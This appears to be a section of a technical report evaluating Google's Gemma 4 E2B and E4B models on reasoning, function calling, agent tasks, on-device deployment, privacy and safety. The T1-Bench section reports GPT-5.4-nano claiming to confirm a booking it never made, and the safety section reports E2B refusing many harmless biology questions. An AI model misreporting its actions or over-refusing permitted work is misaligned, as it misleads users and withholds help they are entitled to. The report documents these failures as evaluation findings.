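| AIME 2026 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 3,691 | 6,829 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.1 | 58.7 | 1,979 | 3,646 |
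| BigCodeBench (1,140 Python tasks) | 36.7 | 36.8 | 608 | 1,227 |

Thinking roughly doubled the output. With it, E4B solved four more of the 60 AIME problems and about two more of the 1,140 Python tasks. The GPQA gain is also small, but other tests support it. Artificial Analysis's scores rise by nearly 3 points for both models, from 40.5 to 43.3 for E2B and from 54.9 to 57.6 for E4B. Design for Online republished these scores in *Gemma 4 E2B (Reasoning)* (2026) and on its page for E4B.

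The token counts help explain why the gains are small. With thinking off, E4B still writes nearly 3,700 tokens per AIME problem, so it already works through the problem in its visible answer. Turning thinking on gives it more room to reason.

SciCode is an exception. Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 24.4% for E4B with thinking and only 3.9% without. Gemma 3 27B gets 21.0% without thinking, so E4B's 3.9% may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Either way, E4B needs thinking mode to match the older model on this test.

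Some other small models gain much more from thinking. *Exstill* cites scores for Qwen3 4B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that rise from 41.7 to 55.9 on graduate-level science with thinking. Sharma and colleagues found a larger gap on GPQA Diamond, between 46.7 and 67.2, but they compared two separately trained versions of the model. The thinking version wrote about 8,000 tokens per question, more than twice as many as E4B.

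E4B may be able to reason better than it normally does in thinking mode. Sharma and colleagues used correctly solved problems to work out how the model's internal numbers typically change between reading a prompt and thinking about it. For each new problem, they calculated a vector that approximates this change and inserted it as a single token before the model began to write. With thinking on, E4B's AIME 2026 score rose from 43.3 to 53.3, and its output became about a fifth shorter. The ten-point gain represents only three problems, but the vector improved E4B's score in all eight comparisons, with thinking on or off.

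Thinking can also help with simpler tasks. *SmartIntent* (2026) tested how well small models turn requests to a building's control system into JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. Thinking raised E2B's share of valid outputs by 12.0 percentage points on the normal workload and 5.3 on a harder one. But on the normal workload, E2B took almost four times as long and used about four times as much energy. With Qwen3.5-4B, a newer Alibaba model, thinking reduced the share of valid outputs by 19.1 points, so developers have to test the setting on their own task.

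Thinking does not always help larger models either. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning from images, thinking raised E4B's score from 51.0 to 53.8 but lowered 31B's from 65.4 to 56.8.

### A test with conflicting arguments

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can handle conclusions that hold only until a stronger argument defeats them. For example, one rule might imply that Tweety can fly because it is a bird, and another that it can't because it is a penguin. The model has to work out which claims survive, find what defeats a claim, or change the rules so that a chosen claim wins. The benchmark has 1,440 problems, nearly all in formal notation. A program checks the answers, and an answer counts only if every part is right.

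| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.4% | 22.4% |

Thinking nearly doubled 31B's score but helped E2B and E4B solve only a few more problems each. Even on the easiest third of the benchmark, E4B solved only about one problem in ten. *Exstill* offers a possible explanation, citing earlier research in which extra thinking let a small model beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model could partly solve. Extra thinking helps little if a model nearly always goes wrong early on.

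Size alone can't explain E4B's result, because Qwen3.5-4B solves almost six times as many problems. Training matters a great deal. Deveci and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on held-out problems from 20.4% to 53.3% by training it on newly generated problems of the same kind. The same method might work less well on E2B, because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward.

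The benchmark is also much harder than most requests to a phone assistant. Deveci and colleagues also compared 12 model settings, including E2B with thinking on, on LogicBench, an easier logic test. All 12 scored between 81.7% and 85.5%.

### How long the user waits

E2B generates 52 tokens per second on a Galaxy S26 Ultra's graphics chip, so 2,000 tokens of thinking take about 38 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 5, it generates 8 tokens per second, and the same amount of thinking takes over four minutes. At the 5 watts assumed earlier for a phone, the Galaxy would use about 0.3% of its battery to generate the 2,000 tokens.

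E4B is slower, at 22 tokens per second on the Galaxy. It takes a minute and a half to generate 2,000 tokens and more than five minutes for the average AIME problem. The drafter can shorten these times, but nobody has published its speed on thinking tokens specifically.

Developers can limit the wait by capping the number of thinking tokens. *MedPsy* (2026) describes a test of this on medical questions with the thinking version of Qwen3 4B. When the model reached the cap, the software inserted an instruction saying its budget was used up. A cap of 300 tokens cut off 99% of the thoughts but lowered the score only from 63.2 to 59.5. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, the score was 62.0.

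Longer final answers offset part of the saving, growing from 451 to 677 tokens when the model's thoughts were capped at 300. Still, the result suggests that a small part of the thinking can provide most of the benefit, at least on questions that depend heavily on knowledge. The cap might hurt performance more on maths problems, since a calculation that stops halfway may be useless.

### Rival small models

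Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models are the closest rivals, and they score higher on most of these tests. They have no PLE tables, so their effective parameter count is the total without the image encoder. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 4B* lists the 4B model at 4.7 billion total parameters. All scores below are with thinking on.

| Model | Effective parameters | Total parameters | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
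|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3B | 5.1B | 60.0 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | About 2B | About 2B | 66.5 | 51.6 | Not given |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5B | 8B | 69.4 | 58.6 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Under 4.7B | 4.7B | 79.1 | 76.2 | 55.8 |

The Qwen scores come from Alibaba's model cards, as given in *Qwen3.5 4B* and in copies by AlphaNeural and Mirai. Deveci and colleagues got similar results for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU-Pro (79.7) and GPQA Diamond (74.4). Their LiveCodeBench score of 73.2 is far above Alibaba's 55.8, so the small gap between E4B and Qwen3.5-4B in the last column is unreliable.

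Each Qwen model beats its Gemma counterpart by a clear margin on the two knowledge and science tests, with about as many parameters as the Gemma model's effective count and far fewer than its total. On Artificial Analysis's index in spring 2026, Qwen3.5-4B scored 27 and E4B scored 19, while Qwen3.5-2B scored 16 and E2B scored 15.

Gemma 4 scores higher than Qwen3.5 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but lower on IFBench, a harder test of the same skill. On IFEval, E2B scores 94.6 and Qwen3.5-2B 78.6, while E4B scores 96.7 and Qwen3.5-4B 89.8. On IFBench, E2B scores 38.0 and Qwen3.5-2B 41.3, while E4B scores 44.0 and Qwen3.5-4B 59.2. IFEval scores also depend heavily on the test setup, since TheStageAI measured only 75.2 for the uncompressed E2B.

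The Gemma models may have an advantage in languages other than English. E2B scores 67.4 on MMMLU, compared with 56.9 for Qwen3.5-2B, but the Qwen model ran without thinking, which may explain part of the gap.

The main drawback of the Qwen models is how many tokens they generate. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that the 4B model needed about 240 million output tokens to complete the index and the 2B model about 390 million, while the much larger Qwen3.5-27B needed 98 million. Long outputs can make even a tiny model use a lot of energy. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-0.8B, which thinks by default, used about ten times as much energy per prompt as models of similar design.

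Sharma and colleagues found that the thinking version of Qwen3 4B solved 70.0% of AIME 2026 problems and E4B solved 43.3%, but Qwen generated 20,600 tokens per problem, three times as many as E4B. Generating that many tokens at E4B's speed on the Galaxy phone would take almost 16 minutes. Without thinking, Qwen solved 40.0% and generated 9,400 tokens per problem, more than E4B did with thinking on. E4B may therefore be as good a choice as Qwen for this kind of problem if the user can wait only a few minutes.

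E4B has no such advantage on Python tasks. On BigCodeBench, Qwen3 4B without thinking solved 38.2% of tasks using 409 tokens per task, while E4B solved 36.7% using 608.

By November 2026, stronger competitors had appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 E4B* gives the model 5 points on a newer, harder version of the index, half the median for open models in its size class. But the class includes every model from 4 to 40 billion total parameters, most of which wouldn't fit on a phone. E4B also used about a fifth as many tokens as the median model.

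### How often the models make up facts

E2B and E4B have less factual knowledge than larger models, but they are better at declining to answer when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't lower it.

| Model | AA-Omniscience score |
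|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −20 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −45 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | −48 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −57 |

Qwen3.5-4B answered 12.8% of the questions correctly. It answered 80% of the rest incorrectly instead of declining, or about 70% of all questions. If E4B got no more right than Qwen did, its score of −20 means it got at most 33% wrong and declined at least 54%.

According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, training on examples that encourage hedging, refusals and reliance on facts in the prompt made the models more accurate. Google DeepMind doesn't describe using these examples only for the small models, so they don't explain why E2B and E4B guess less than 31B.

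A score of −24 is still poor. If E2B answers 10% of these questions correctly, it answers 34% incorrectly, which is more than three wrong answers for every right one. Everyday questions are easier, but an app that has to get names, dates or doses right should put the relevant facts in the prompt instead of relying on the model's recall.

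## Function calling and agent tasks

Function calling lets a language model use other software. The model outputs a structured request with a function's name and arguments (its inputs), and the surrounding program runs the function. Developers call a system an agent when the model works towards a goal through a series of such calls, choosing each one based on earlier results.

### One complete exchange

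Google demonstrates the format on E2B with a function that returns the weather:

1. The program declares the function in the system turn. The declaration has a name, `get_current_weather`, a short description, and two arguments: a required `location` and an optional `unit`, either Celsius or Fahrenheit.
2. The user asks about the weather in Tokyo.
3. The model outputs `call:get_current_weather{location:"Tokyo, JP"}` between two markers that open and close a call. It then outputs the marker that opens a result, and generation stops.
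4. The program extracts the name and the argument, runs the function, and adds `response:get_current_weather{temperature:15,weather:"sunny"}` to the conversation.
5. The model continues from there and tells the user that it is 15 degrees Celsius and sunny in Tokyo.

The real format uses a special token in place of each quotation mark. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* explains that this keeps punctuation inside a value separate from the call's own punctuation. Without the token, a quotation mark in a text message could end the value too early.

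The model only produces text, so the program has to run the function itself. Google tells developers to check the function name and arguments first. Its own example code skips this check and would run any function the model named. Google labels this as dangerous and recommends a fixed list of allowed functions.

The weather function in Google's example is a stand-in that returns 15 degrees and sunshine for every city. When asked whether it's a good time for a run in Seoul, the model receives this fake result, which it cannot distinguish from real data, and recommends going.

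Declarations also take up space in the prompt. *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (Lee, 2026) tested a catalogue of 70 phone and file actions. The average prompt was 7,987 tokens long with all 70 declared, compared with 916 for a shortlist of five. On the main processor of a Galaxy S26 Ultra, E2B would need about 14 seconds to process the longer prompt and under 2 seconds for the shorter one. A program can process a fixed set of declarations once and reuse the KV cache, but this rarely works if the shortlist changes with every request.

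### What constrained output can guarantee

Small models sometimes produce calls that a program can't read, for example because a bracket is missing. Constrained output prevents this. Before the software picks each token, it rules out every token that would break the required format. If the model is filling in a `unit` field that accepts only Celsius or Fahrenheit, only the tokens for those two values remain. Programs mostly use this method to force valid JSON, but it works for any format with fixed rules. LiteRT-LM supports it, and Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) says that it keeps tool calls "reliable in production".

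The method can guarantee that a finished call has the right structure, uses a declared function and has arguments of the right type, but not that the function or the values are right. For example, it would accept "Toronto, CA" as a location even if the right value were "Tokyo, JP". A call can also be incomplete if the model reaches its token limit partway through.

Very small models can fail at function calling mainly because they get the output format wrong. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested five older models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts named the function and listed every value, so the models only had to copy them into JSON. Of 1,000 attempts, 658 failed, and in 588 of those the program reading the output could not recover valid JSON. Constraining the output to valid JSON would have made these 588 calls readable, though not necessarily correct.

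A model also has to recognise when no function fits. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested this in English and Korean with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Lee constrained their output to ten function names or "None", so the models could always decline. The constraint improved accuracy when one of the functions fitted. When none did, it lowered accuracy in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points compared with free output. The constraint forced models to choose an option immediately, when they might otherwise have explained why nothing fitted.

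Constraints can also block function calls altogether. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a system that required JSON answers while function calling was enabled. The JSON rules excluded the tokens that open a call, so several open-weight models stopped calling functions. A developer can avoid this by applying the JSON rules only to the final answer, or by writing rules that also allow function calls.

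### Agent benchmarks

In Tau2, the model works as a customer-service agent. It talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules, and uses functions to look up and change records. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has functions to use, so the model has to guide the customer through some of the steps. Terminal Bench Hard consists of difficult tasks at a computer's command line. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives these scores, in percent:

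| Test | E2B | E4B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2, airline | 31.0 | 52.0 | 75.0 | 39.0 |
| Tau2, retail | 34.6 | 67.1 | 86.4 | 6.6 |
| Tau2, telecom | 19.7 | 18.4 | 69.3 | 3.1 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 3.0 | 8.0 | 36.0 | 4.0 |

E4B completes about two thirds of the retail tasks, nearly twice as many as E2B, but both fail about four out of five telecom tasks. The Gemma 4 models used thinking mode.

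Google DeepMind's model card lists Tau2 averages of 24.5 for E2B and 42.2 for E4B, but the three scores in the report average 28.4 and 45.8. The two documents agree for the three larger Gemma 4 models and Gemma 3 27B. Google DeepMind doesn't explain the difference in either document, but it may have retested only the small models before publishing the report.

The best independent test is *T1-Bench* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Capital One, an American bank. Models had to search for and book flights, hotels, restaurants and other services for a simulated customer. A run counted as correct only if the model made every expected call with the right arguments and got the expected results. Each model tried each task three times.

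| Model | Expected functions called | Expected arguments right | Correct at least once in three runs | Correct in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 94.6% | 86.1% | 56.0% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95.3% | 87.0% | 54.7% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 89.5% | 61.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1% | 88.1% | 50.7% | 34.5% |

Both small models nearly always call the right functions, but they succeed on every attempt for only about a third of the tasks. E4B outperforms E2B mainly in consistency.

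These scores don't establish that E4B is as good an agent as Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring compares each run with one reference solution, so a model that solves the task in another way can fail. The simulated customer was also a Gemma 4 model, which may have helped the Gemma models being tested. Extra calls aren't penalised, so a model could pass even if it booked a hotel nobody asked for.

Winata and colleagues also show why developers shouldn't judge an agent by its final message. In one conversation, GPT-5.4-nano told the customer it was confirming a flight booking but never called the booking function. The second language model that rated the conversations gave this one full marks.

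Larger models are unreliable on long tasks too. Every model in *T1-Bench* scored zero on tasks that combined eight or eleven services. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step work in real software products, the best model solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% all three times.

### Why errors multiply over several steps

If a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, the chance of getting them all right is:

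$$P = p^n$$

With 90% accuracy per step, a five-step task succeeds $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

This helps explain how E4B can get 87% of arguments right in *T1-Bench* and still fail so many tasks. If a task needed five arguments, the formula would predict success in about half of runs. E4B's actual success rate must be between 35.6%, the share of tasks it solved in every run, and 54.7%, the share it solved at least once.

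The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. In practice, one error often causes others. Winata and colleagues describe a trip-planning task in which GPT-5.4-nano took "Washington" to mean the state. It spent 21 of its 25 turns searching for flights from the wrong cities and never got to the hotel, the sights or the rental car. Lee's *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* cites research in which long runs were less reliable than the accuracy of single steps would suggest.

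Checking each step can help a great deal. Suppose the program detects every error and lets the model retry once, with the same 90% chance of success. Accuracy per step rises to 99%, and the five-step task succeeds 95% of the time. A program can easily detect a missing argument or a date in the past, but it's harder to detect that the model has picked the wrong one of two contacts named Anna.

### What Google offers on phones

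Google demonstrates function calling in AI Edge Gallery, a free app for Android and iOS. Its Agent Skills feature, which Google launched with Gemma 4, runs on E2B or E4B. Weinmeister's *On-Device AI with the Google AI Edge Gallery and Gemma 4* describes each skill as a small package with a text file of instructions. At first, the prompt contains only the skills' names and descriptions, which keeps it short. When a request matches a skill, the model invokes it.

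A skill can run JavaScript in a hidden browser window or use a phone function, such as sending an email or a text message. The built-in skills include Wikipedia searches, maps, QR codes and a mood diary. The model runs offline, but a skill that searches Wikipedia needs an internet connection. Google reports that LiteRT-LM can process 4,000 input tokens across two skills in under three seconds on a graphics chip.

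In May, Google added experimental support on Android for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. *A Smarter Google AI Edge Gallery* (Pang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that Gemma 4 chooses the tool and writes the call on the phone, and a server carries it out. The server can be the user's home computer or a cloud service. Pang and colleagues advise developers to keep tool descriptions and results short.

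The same update added scheduled reminders. A user can ask for a nightly reminder to log their mood, and tapping the notification opens the app and starts a session with the model. The user still has to start each session, so the model is not yet an agent that works in the background.

The app's Mobile Actions feature turns commands such as "Turn on the flashlight" into phone functions. It runs not on Gemma 4 but on FunctionGemma, a 270-million-parameter model that Google built from Gemma 3 specifically for function calling. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) reports that FunctionGemma processes 1,916 tokens per second in prefill and 142 in decode on the CPU of a Pixel 7 Pro. That is about three times as fast as E2B on the CPU of the much newer Galaxy S26 Ultra.

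### Smaller specialist models

FunctionGemma has less than an eighth of E2B's effective parameters, and Google intends developers to train it further for their own functions. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* trains it for seven functions: turning the flashlight on, turning it off, creating a contact, sending an email, showing a place on a map, opening the Wi-Fi settings and creating a calendar event. According to Google figures reported by VentureBeat, this training raised accuracy from 58% to 85%.

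An independent test shows both the strength and the weakness of such training. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, wrote a new set of 15 functions, including phone calls, text messages, screenshots and screen brightness. They then compared four versions of the model:

| Version of FunctionGemma | Google's 7 functions | The 15 functions |
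|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| Google's Mobile Actions version | 90.3% | 17.2% |
| Trained on the 15 functions | 60.2% | 76.5% |
| Trained on both sets | 82.3% | 76.5% |

Google's version does worse on the 15 functions than the model it started from. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee suspect it tends to call the functions it was trained on even when they don't fit. Training on both sets largely solves the problem but lowers the score on Google's functions by 8 points.

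The 76.5% score counts missing optional settings as errors, although the phone would fill them in with defaults. These made up most of the remaining errors. When Rezagholizadeh and Samiee stopped counting them as errors, the version trained on the 15 functions scored 100% on them, and the version trained on both scored 96.0%. Real users would probably get worse results, because a language model wrote both the training and the test requests.

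Choosing the right function from Google's seven is also an easy test. In *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, a simple text-matching index picked the right function for 98.9% of the requests in Google's dataset, without a language model. With Lee's 70 actions, the index picked correctly for 162 of 164 requests that used words close to the action's description, but for only 85 of 166 that paraphrased it. It also chose an action for 134 of 150 requests that it should have passed on to a server. Lee had planned to include E4B in the comparison, but the server software could not load it.

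Speed also depends on the app. In Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's demonstration app, one command took about 13 seconds on a Pixel 8 Pro. At the speeds Google measured on the older Pixel 7 Pro, processing a 1,000-token prompt and generating a 50-token call should take about one second.

Nobody has published a direct comparison of FunctionGemma with E2B or E4B on the same phone functions. For a short, fixed list of commands, FunctionGemma is the natural first choice, because its file is 286 MB and it leaves most of the phone's memory free. E2B is a better fit if the functions change often, if requests depend on a photo or an earlier conversation, or if the developer has no training data.

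### Can the small models run autonomous agents?

E2B and E4B can do the basic work of an agent: call a function, use the result and choose the next step. But neither is reliable enough to complete long tasks without supervision. Even in retail, its best area of Tau2, E4B fails a third of the tasks. Google DeepMind nevertheless promises "highly capable autonomous agents" in its model card, and Google's launch post describes "multi-step planning" and "autonomous action" on the device.

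The claim holds best for tasks that need one or two calls, involve only a few clearly different functions, and are easy to undo. Examples are turning on a light, looking up an article or adding a calendar entry. For emails, purchases and bookings, the app should show the details and wait for the user's approval. This approval step also offers some protection if a web page or message contains malicious instructions.

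When the steps are always the same, a developer can write the sequence into the program and use the model only for steps that require interpreting language. This makes the model less autonomous but more useful. If the model is 90% accurate at each step it handles, a five-step task succeeds 81% of the time when the model handles two of the steps, compared with 59% when it handles all five.

A larger model is a better choice for open-ended tasks with many steps. On Tau2's telecom tasks, Gemma 4 31B scores 69.3, while E2B and E4B both score below 20. Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma* suggests combining models by handling common commands on the device and passing harder requests to a larger model. E2B or E4B could fill either role, but the app needs a reliable way to identify the harder requests, and small models often fail to recognise when none of their functions fit.

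## Uses of local deployment and their effects on privacy and safety

E2B and E4B can be installed on a device in several ways, and the method determines who can update or fix the model.

| Route | Who supplies and updates the model | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Android's shared model | Google | Recent phones only, no use in the background |
| An app's own model | The app's developer | Several gigabytes of storage for each app |
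| Chrome's built-in model | Google | Desktop computers only, about 20 GB of free space |
| A website's own model | The website's operator | A large download for each site |
| A Raspberry Pi or Jetson board | The board's owner | Low speed on the Pi, manual updates |

### Phones

AICore is the part of Android that runs Gemini Nano for other apps. An app sends it a prompt and receives the answer. All apps share one copy of the model, so the phone downloads and stores it only once.

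Gemini Nano is closely related to the small Gemma models. According to Google (2025), the version on the Pixel 10 has the same architecture as Gemma 3n. Its successor, Gemini Nano 4, comes in two sizes. 9to5Google reports that the Fast version is based on E2B and the Full version on E4B. Chou and Chang promise that Gemini Nano 4 will run up to four times as fast as earlier versions and use up to 60% less battery, but they don't specify the phone or task.

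In July, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables* that the first phones with Gemini Nano 4 were Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8, Fold 8 Ultra and Flip 8. By late August, Google's list of Nano 4 phones also included the four Pixel 11 models, for a total of seven, according to Li (2026) in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*. Google (2026) says that Gemini Nano, counting all versions, was already available on more than 140 million devices in April, so most of those devices have an older version. An app that uses AICore can therefore get different models on different phones, and the developer has to test it on each version.

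Google also updates the shared model. This saves the developer from distributing a large file, but the app's answers can change even if its code doesn't. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, AICore lets an app use the model only while the app is open on the screen, and returns an error if the app makes too many requests or uses too much battery. An app that transcribes meetings in the background therefore has to run a model another way.

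A developer who gives an app its own model can choose the exact version and retrain it for the task. Google provides a tool that converts a retrained E2B for use in LiteRT-LM. The model changes only when the developer replaces it, which makes results easier to reproduce. But if two apps each have their own copy of E2B, the phone stores it twice, and a faulty model stays on the phone until the developer publishes a replacement and the phone downloads it.

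### Browsers and small boards

Chrome has a built-in model that any website can use with a few lines of code. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome first tests the computer's graphics chip, then downloads a larger or smaller version of Gemini Nano. Chrome replaces the model automatically when a new version appears and deletes it if disk space runs low, even in the middle of a session. A website's code can't detect which version it is using, so the developer may struggle to find out why one visitor gets worse answers than another.

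*Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model takes up about 4 GB, but Chrome needs around 20 GB of free space to install it. According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), Chrome's functions for writing prompts and summaries with Gemini Nano don't work on phones.

Google has begun testing Gemma 4 in Chrome. In June, PiunikaWeb (2026) found a setting in an experimental version of the browser meant to switch the built-in functions to Gemma 4, but could not confirm that it worked. A website can also load the open weights itself with Transformers.js, a library that runs models in the browser. This gives the site's operator control over the version, but visitors have to download gigabytes for that site alone.

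The owner of a small computer board installs the model and decides when to replace it. Google names the Raspberry Pi and Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a board with a graphics chip, as targets for E2B and E4B. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Google measured peak memory use of 1.5 GB for E2B and 3.1 GB for E4B, so speed is usually a bigger obstacle than memory. A board can run for years without a connection and give consistent results, but any faults in the model will remain until the owner replaces it.

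### What people have used the models for

Google's demonstrations show how it intends the models to be used, but not how well they work. Bonggolto reports that in July, Google showed a Pixel 10 identifying plants and landmarks, transcribing lectures and helping mechanics find defective car parts. Google's *Send custom requests to Gemini Nano with GenAI Prompt API* suggests smaller tasks, such as translating messages between a delivery driver and a customer. Accounts from developers and researchers are more useful because they include failures.

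#### Naming the foods in a photo

In *Gemma on Android*, Mayol (2026) describes building Balùa, an app that lists the foods on a plate. Mayol wanted the app to work offline and the photos to stay on the phone. The app ran Gemma 3n E2B, the predecessor of Gemma 4 E2B, on a Pixel 8 Pro.

The model recognised food without any retraining, but each photo took several minutes. The app crashed when it used the graphics chip, so Mayol ran the model on the main processor instead. Mayol also retrained the model to answer in JSON, but it repeated the same list over and over, so the app now removes the duplicates. One attempt to convert the retrained model finished without an error message but produced a model that wrote nonsense.

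The repetition may explain part of the delay. Mayol set a limit of 1,024 tokens, of which the photo takes about 258, so a model stuck in a loop could write around 700 more. An older phone might generate four tokens per second, in which case this would take about three minutes. Gemma 4 on a recent phone should be much faster. A larger model on a server would probably recognise more dishes and work on cheap phones, but the user would have to upload a photo of every meal.

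#### Medical questions without a connection

MAM-AI, an app for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, runs E4B on the phone so that it works offline, but many cheaper phones can't run the model.

A larger model on a server would do better on difficult questions. On the medical image questions in MedXPertQA MM, Gemma 4 31B scores 61.3%, more than twice E4B's score, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The medical passages the app adds to each question can supply missing facts, but they don't help much if the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. A clinic with a reliable connection therefore has good reason to use a larger model and keep E4B for outages.

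#### Transcription

Local transcription suits confidential interviews and places without a signal. E2B transcribes the major languages fairly well, but for other languages the prompt should name the language and script.

Server models still transcribe difficult recordings more accurately. On Abdelkhalik's call-centre recordings, OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe made over a third fewer word errors than the system built on Gemma's audio encoder. The extra errors hardly matter in a shopping list, but they could change the meaning of a customer complaint or a witness interview.

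#### Reading documents

Invoices, contracts and bank statements suit local processing because they are private and often short. In a longer financial document, E4B can first pick out the relevant table, as in Alonso and Lapata's test.

The small models do less well at interpreting crowded pages. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 31B scores 92.0 on questions about infographics, 22 points more than E4B. An app can check some results itself, for example by adding up the items on an invoice and comparing the sum with the total. If they don't match, it can ask the user to check or offer to send the page to a server.

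#### Building controls and sorting text

Interpreting commands locally can keep a building's lights and heating working when the internet fails. In the *SmartIntent* test, E2B produced valid commands more often with thinking mode on, but took much longer. A valid command can still turn off the wrong heater, so the control system needs its own limits on temperature and access. A server model adds little for a simple command such as "turn off the lights in room 12", but it could help with a request that involves several rooms and conditions.

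Afariogun and colleagues found that E2B also sorted about nine in ten news articles correctly. This kind of task suits a small board because the answer is a single word, so users don't have to wait for a long text. A server model might sort some of the remaining articles correctly, but others probably fit more than one topic.

In all these uses, the small models work best when the output is short and a program or person can check it. Privacy and offline access are benefits, but they don't offset the harm from errors such as a wrong dose or a misread contract.

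### What stays on the device, and what can leave it

When a model runs locally, the prompt doesn't have to go to the company that made the model, so that company can't keep the conversation, use it for training or lose it in a data breach. This is the strongest part of the privacy claim, and it holds for any software that actually runs the model on the device.

AICore adds some protection. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of the input or output. It also has no direct internet access. Model downloads go through Private Compute Services, a separate open-source program that outsiders can inspect.

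None of this limits what the app that sends the prompt can do with the data. The app has the user's text before AICore receives it and gets the answer afterwards, so it can save both or send them to its developer. For example, it might upload a prompt with a crash report, or its chat history might be included in a cloud backup.

An app with a local model may not always use it. AI Engineer describes a Google service that runs a request on the phone when Gemini Nano is available and in the cloud when it isn't. The same feature can therefore be private on a new Galaxy but not on a cheaper phone. Developers should tell users when a request goes to the cloud, and ask before sending sensitive material there.

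Tools can also send private information off the phone. If someone asks E4B whether they can take ibuprofen during pregnancy and the model uses the Wikipedia skill in Google's AI Edge Gallery, the model runs on the phone, but the search terms go to Wikipedia and could reveal both the drug and the pregnancy. A tool on a remote server receives whatever the model puts in its request. A tool that reads only files on the phone avoids this exposure.

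A feature that still works in airplane mode must be running locally. But the app could store the conversation and upload it later. Ruling that out requires monitoring the app's network traffic or inspecting its code.

In Chrome, a website rather than an app writes the prompt, receives the answer and can send both to its own server. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* warns that any site with an encrypted connection can run the model without asking for consent or showing that it is in use. TrendAI sells security products, so it has an interest in such warnings. A website can already record what people type into it, so the local model adds less to the privacy risk than to the load on the computer.

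In May, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome downloads the model without asking. A reporter confirmed this for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, and found that the file came back minutes after being deleted. Google replied that users have been able to turn off and remove the model in Chrome's settings since February. This answers the claim that ordinary users can't remove it, but not the complaint that Chrome should have asked before downloading it.

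Hanff later pointed out on the site That Privacy Guy that Google had changed the description of this setting, removing the promise that the models run "without sending your data to Google servers". Hanff suggests that either the promise was false, Google plans to send data in future, or its lawyers were being cautious.

The change alone doesn't show that the model sends any data. The model may run locally while a feature that uses it, such as scam detection, sends its conclusion to Google for a further check. In that case, the old promise would have been too broad. Google still told Engadget that the model works without sending data to the cloud.

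### Safety tests

Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 for content such as hate speech, harassment, sexual material and dangerous instructions. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that models of every size produced few policy violations, did much better than Gemma 3 and 3n, and rarely refused harmless requests. Google DeepMind ran these tests without separate safety filters, so the results should reflect the models themselves.

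The report gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether "minimal" means one violation in a thousand or one in twenty. Its results also cover only text and image input. E2B and E4B also accept speech, and a model that refuses a typed request might not refuse a spoken one.

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tested E2B with 75 biology questions, some harmless and some closer to dangerous subjects. With what the study calls the standard prompt format, E2B refused 65 of them, including many harmless ones. It refused none without that format, and none when answers were limited to 80 tokens, or about 60 words.

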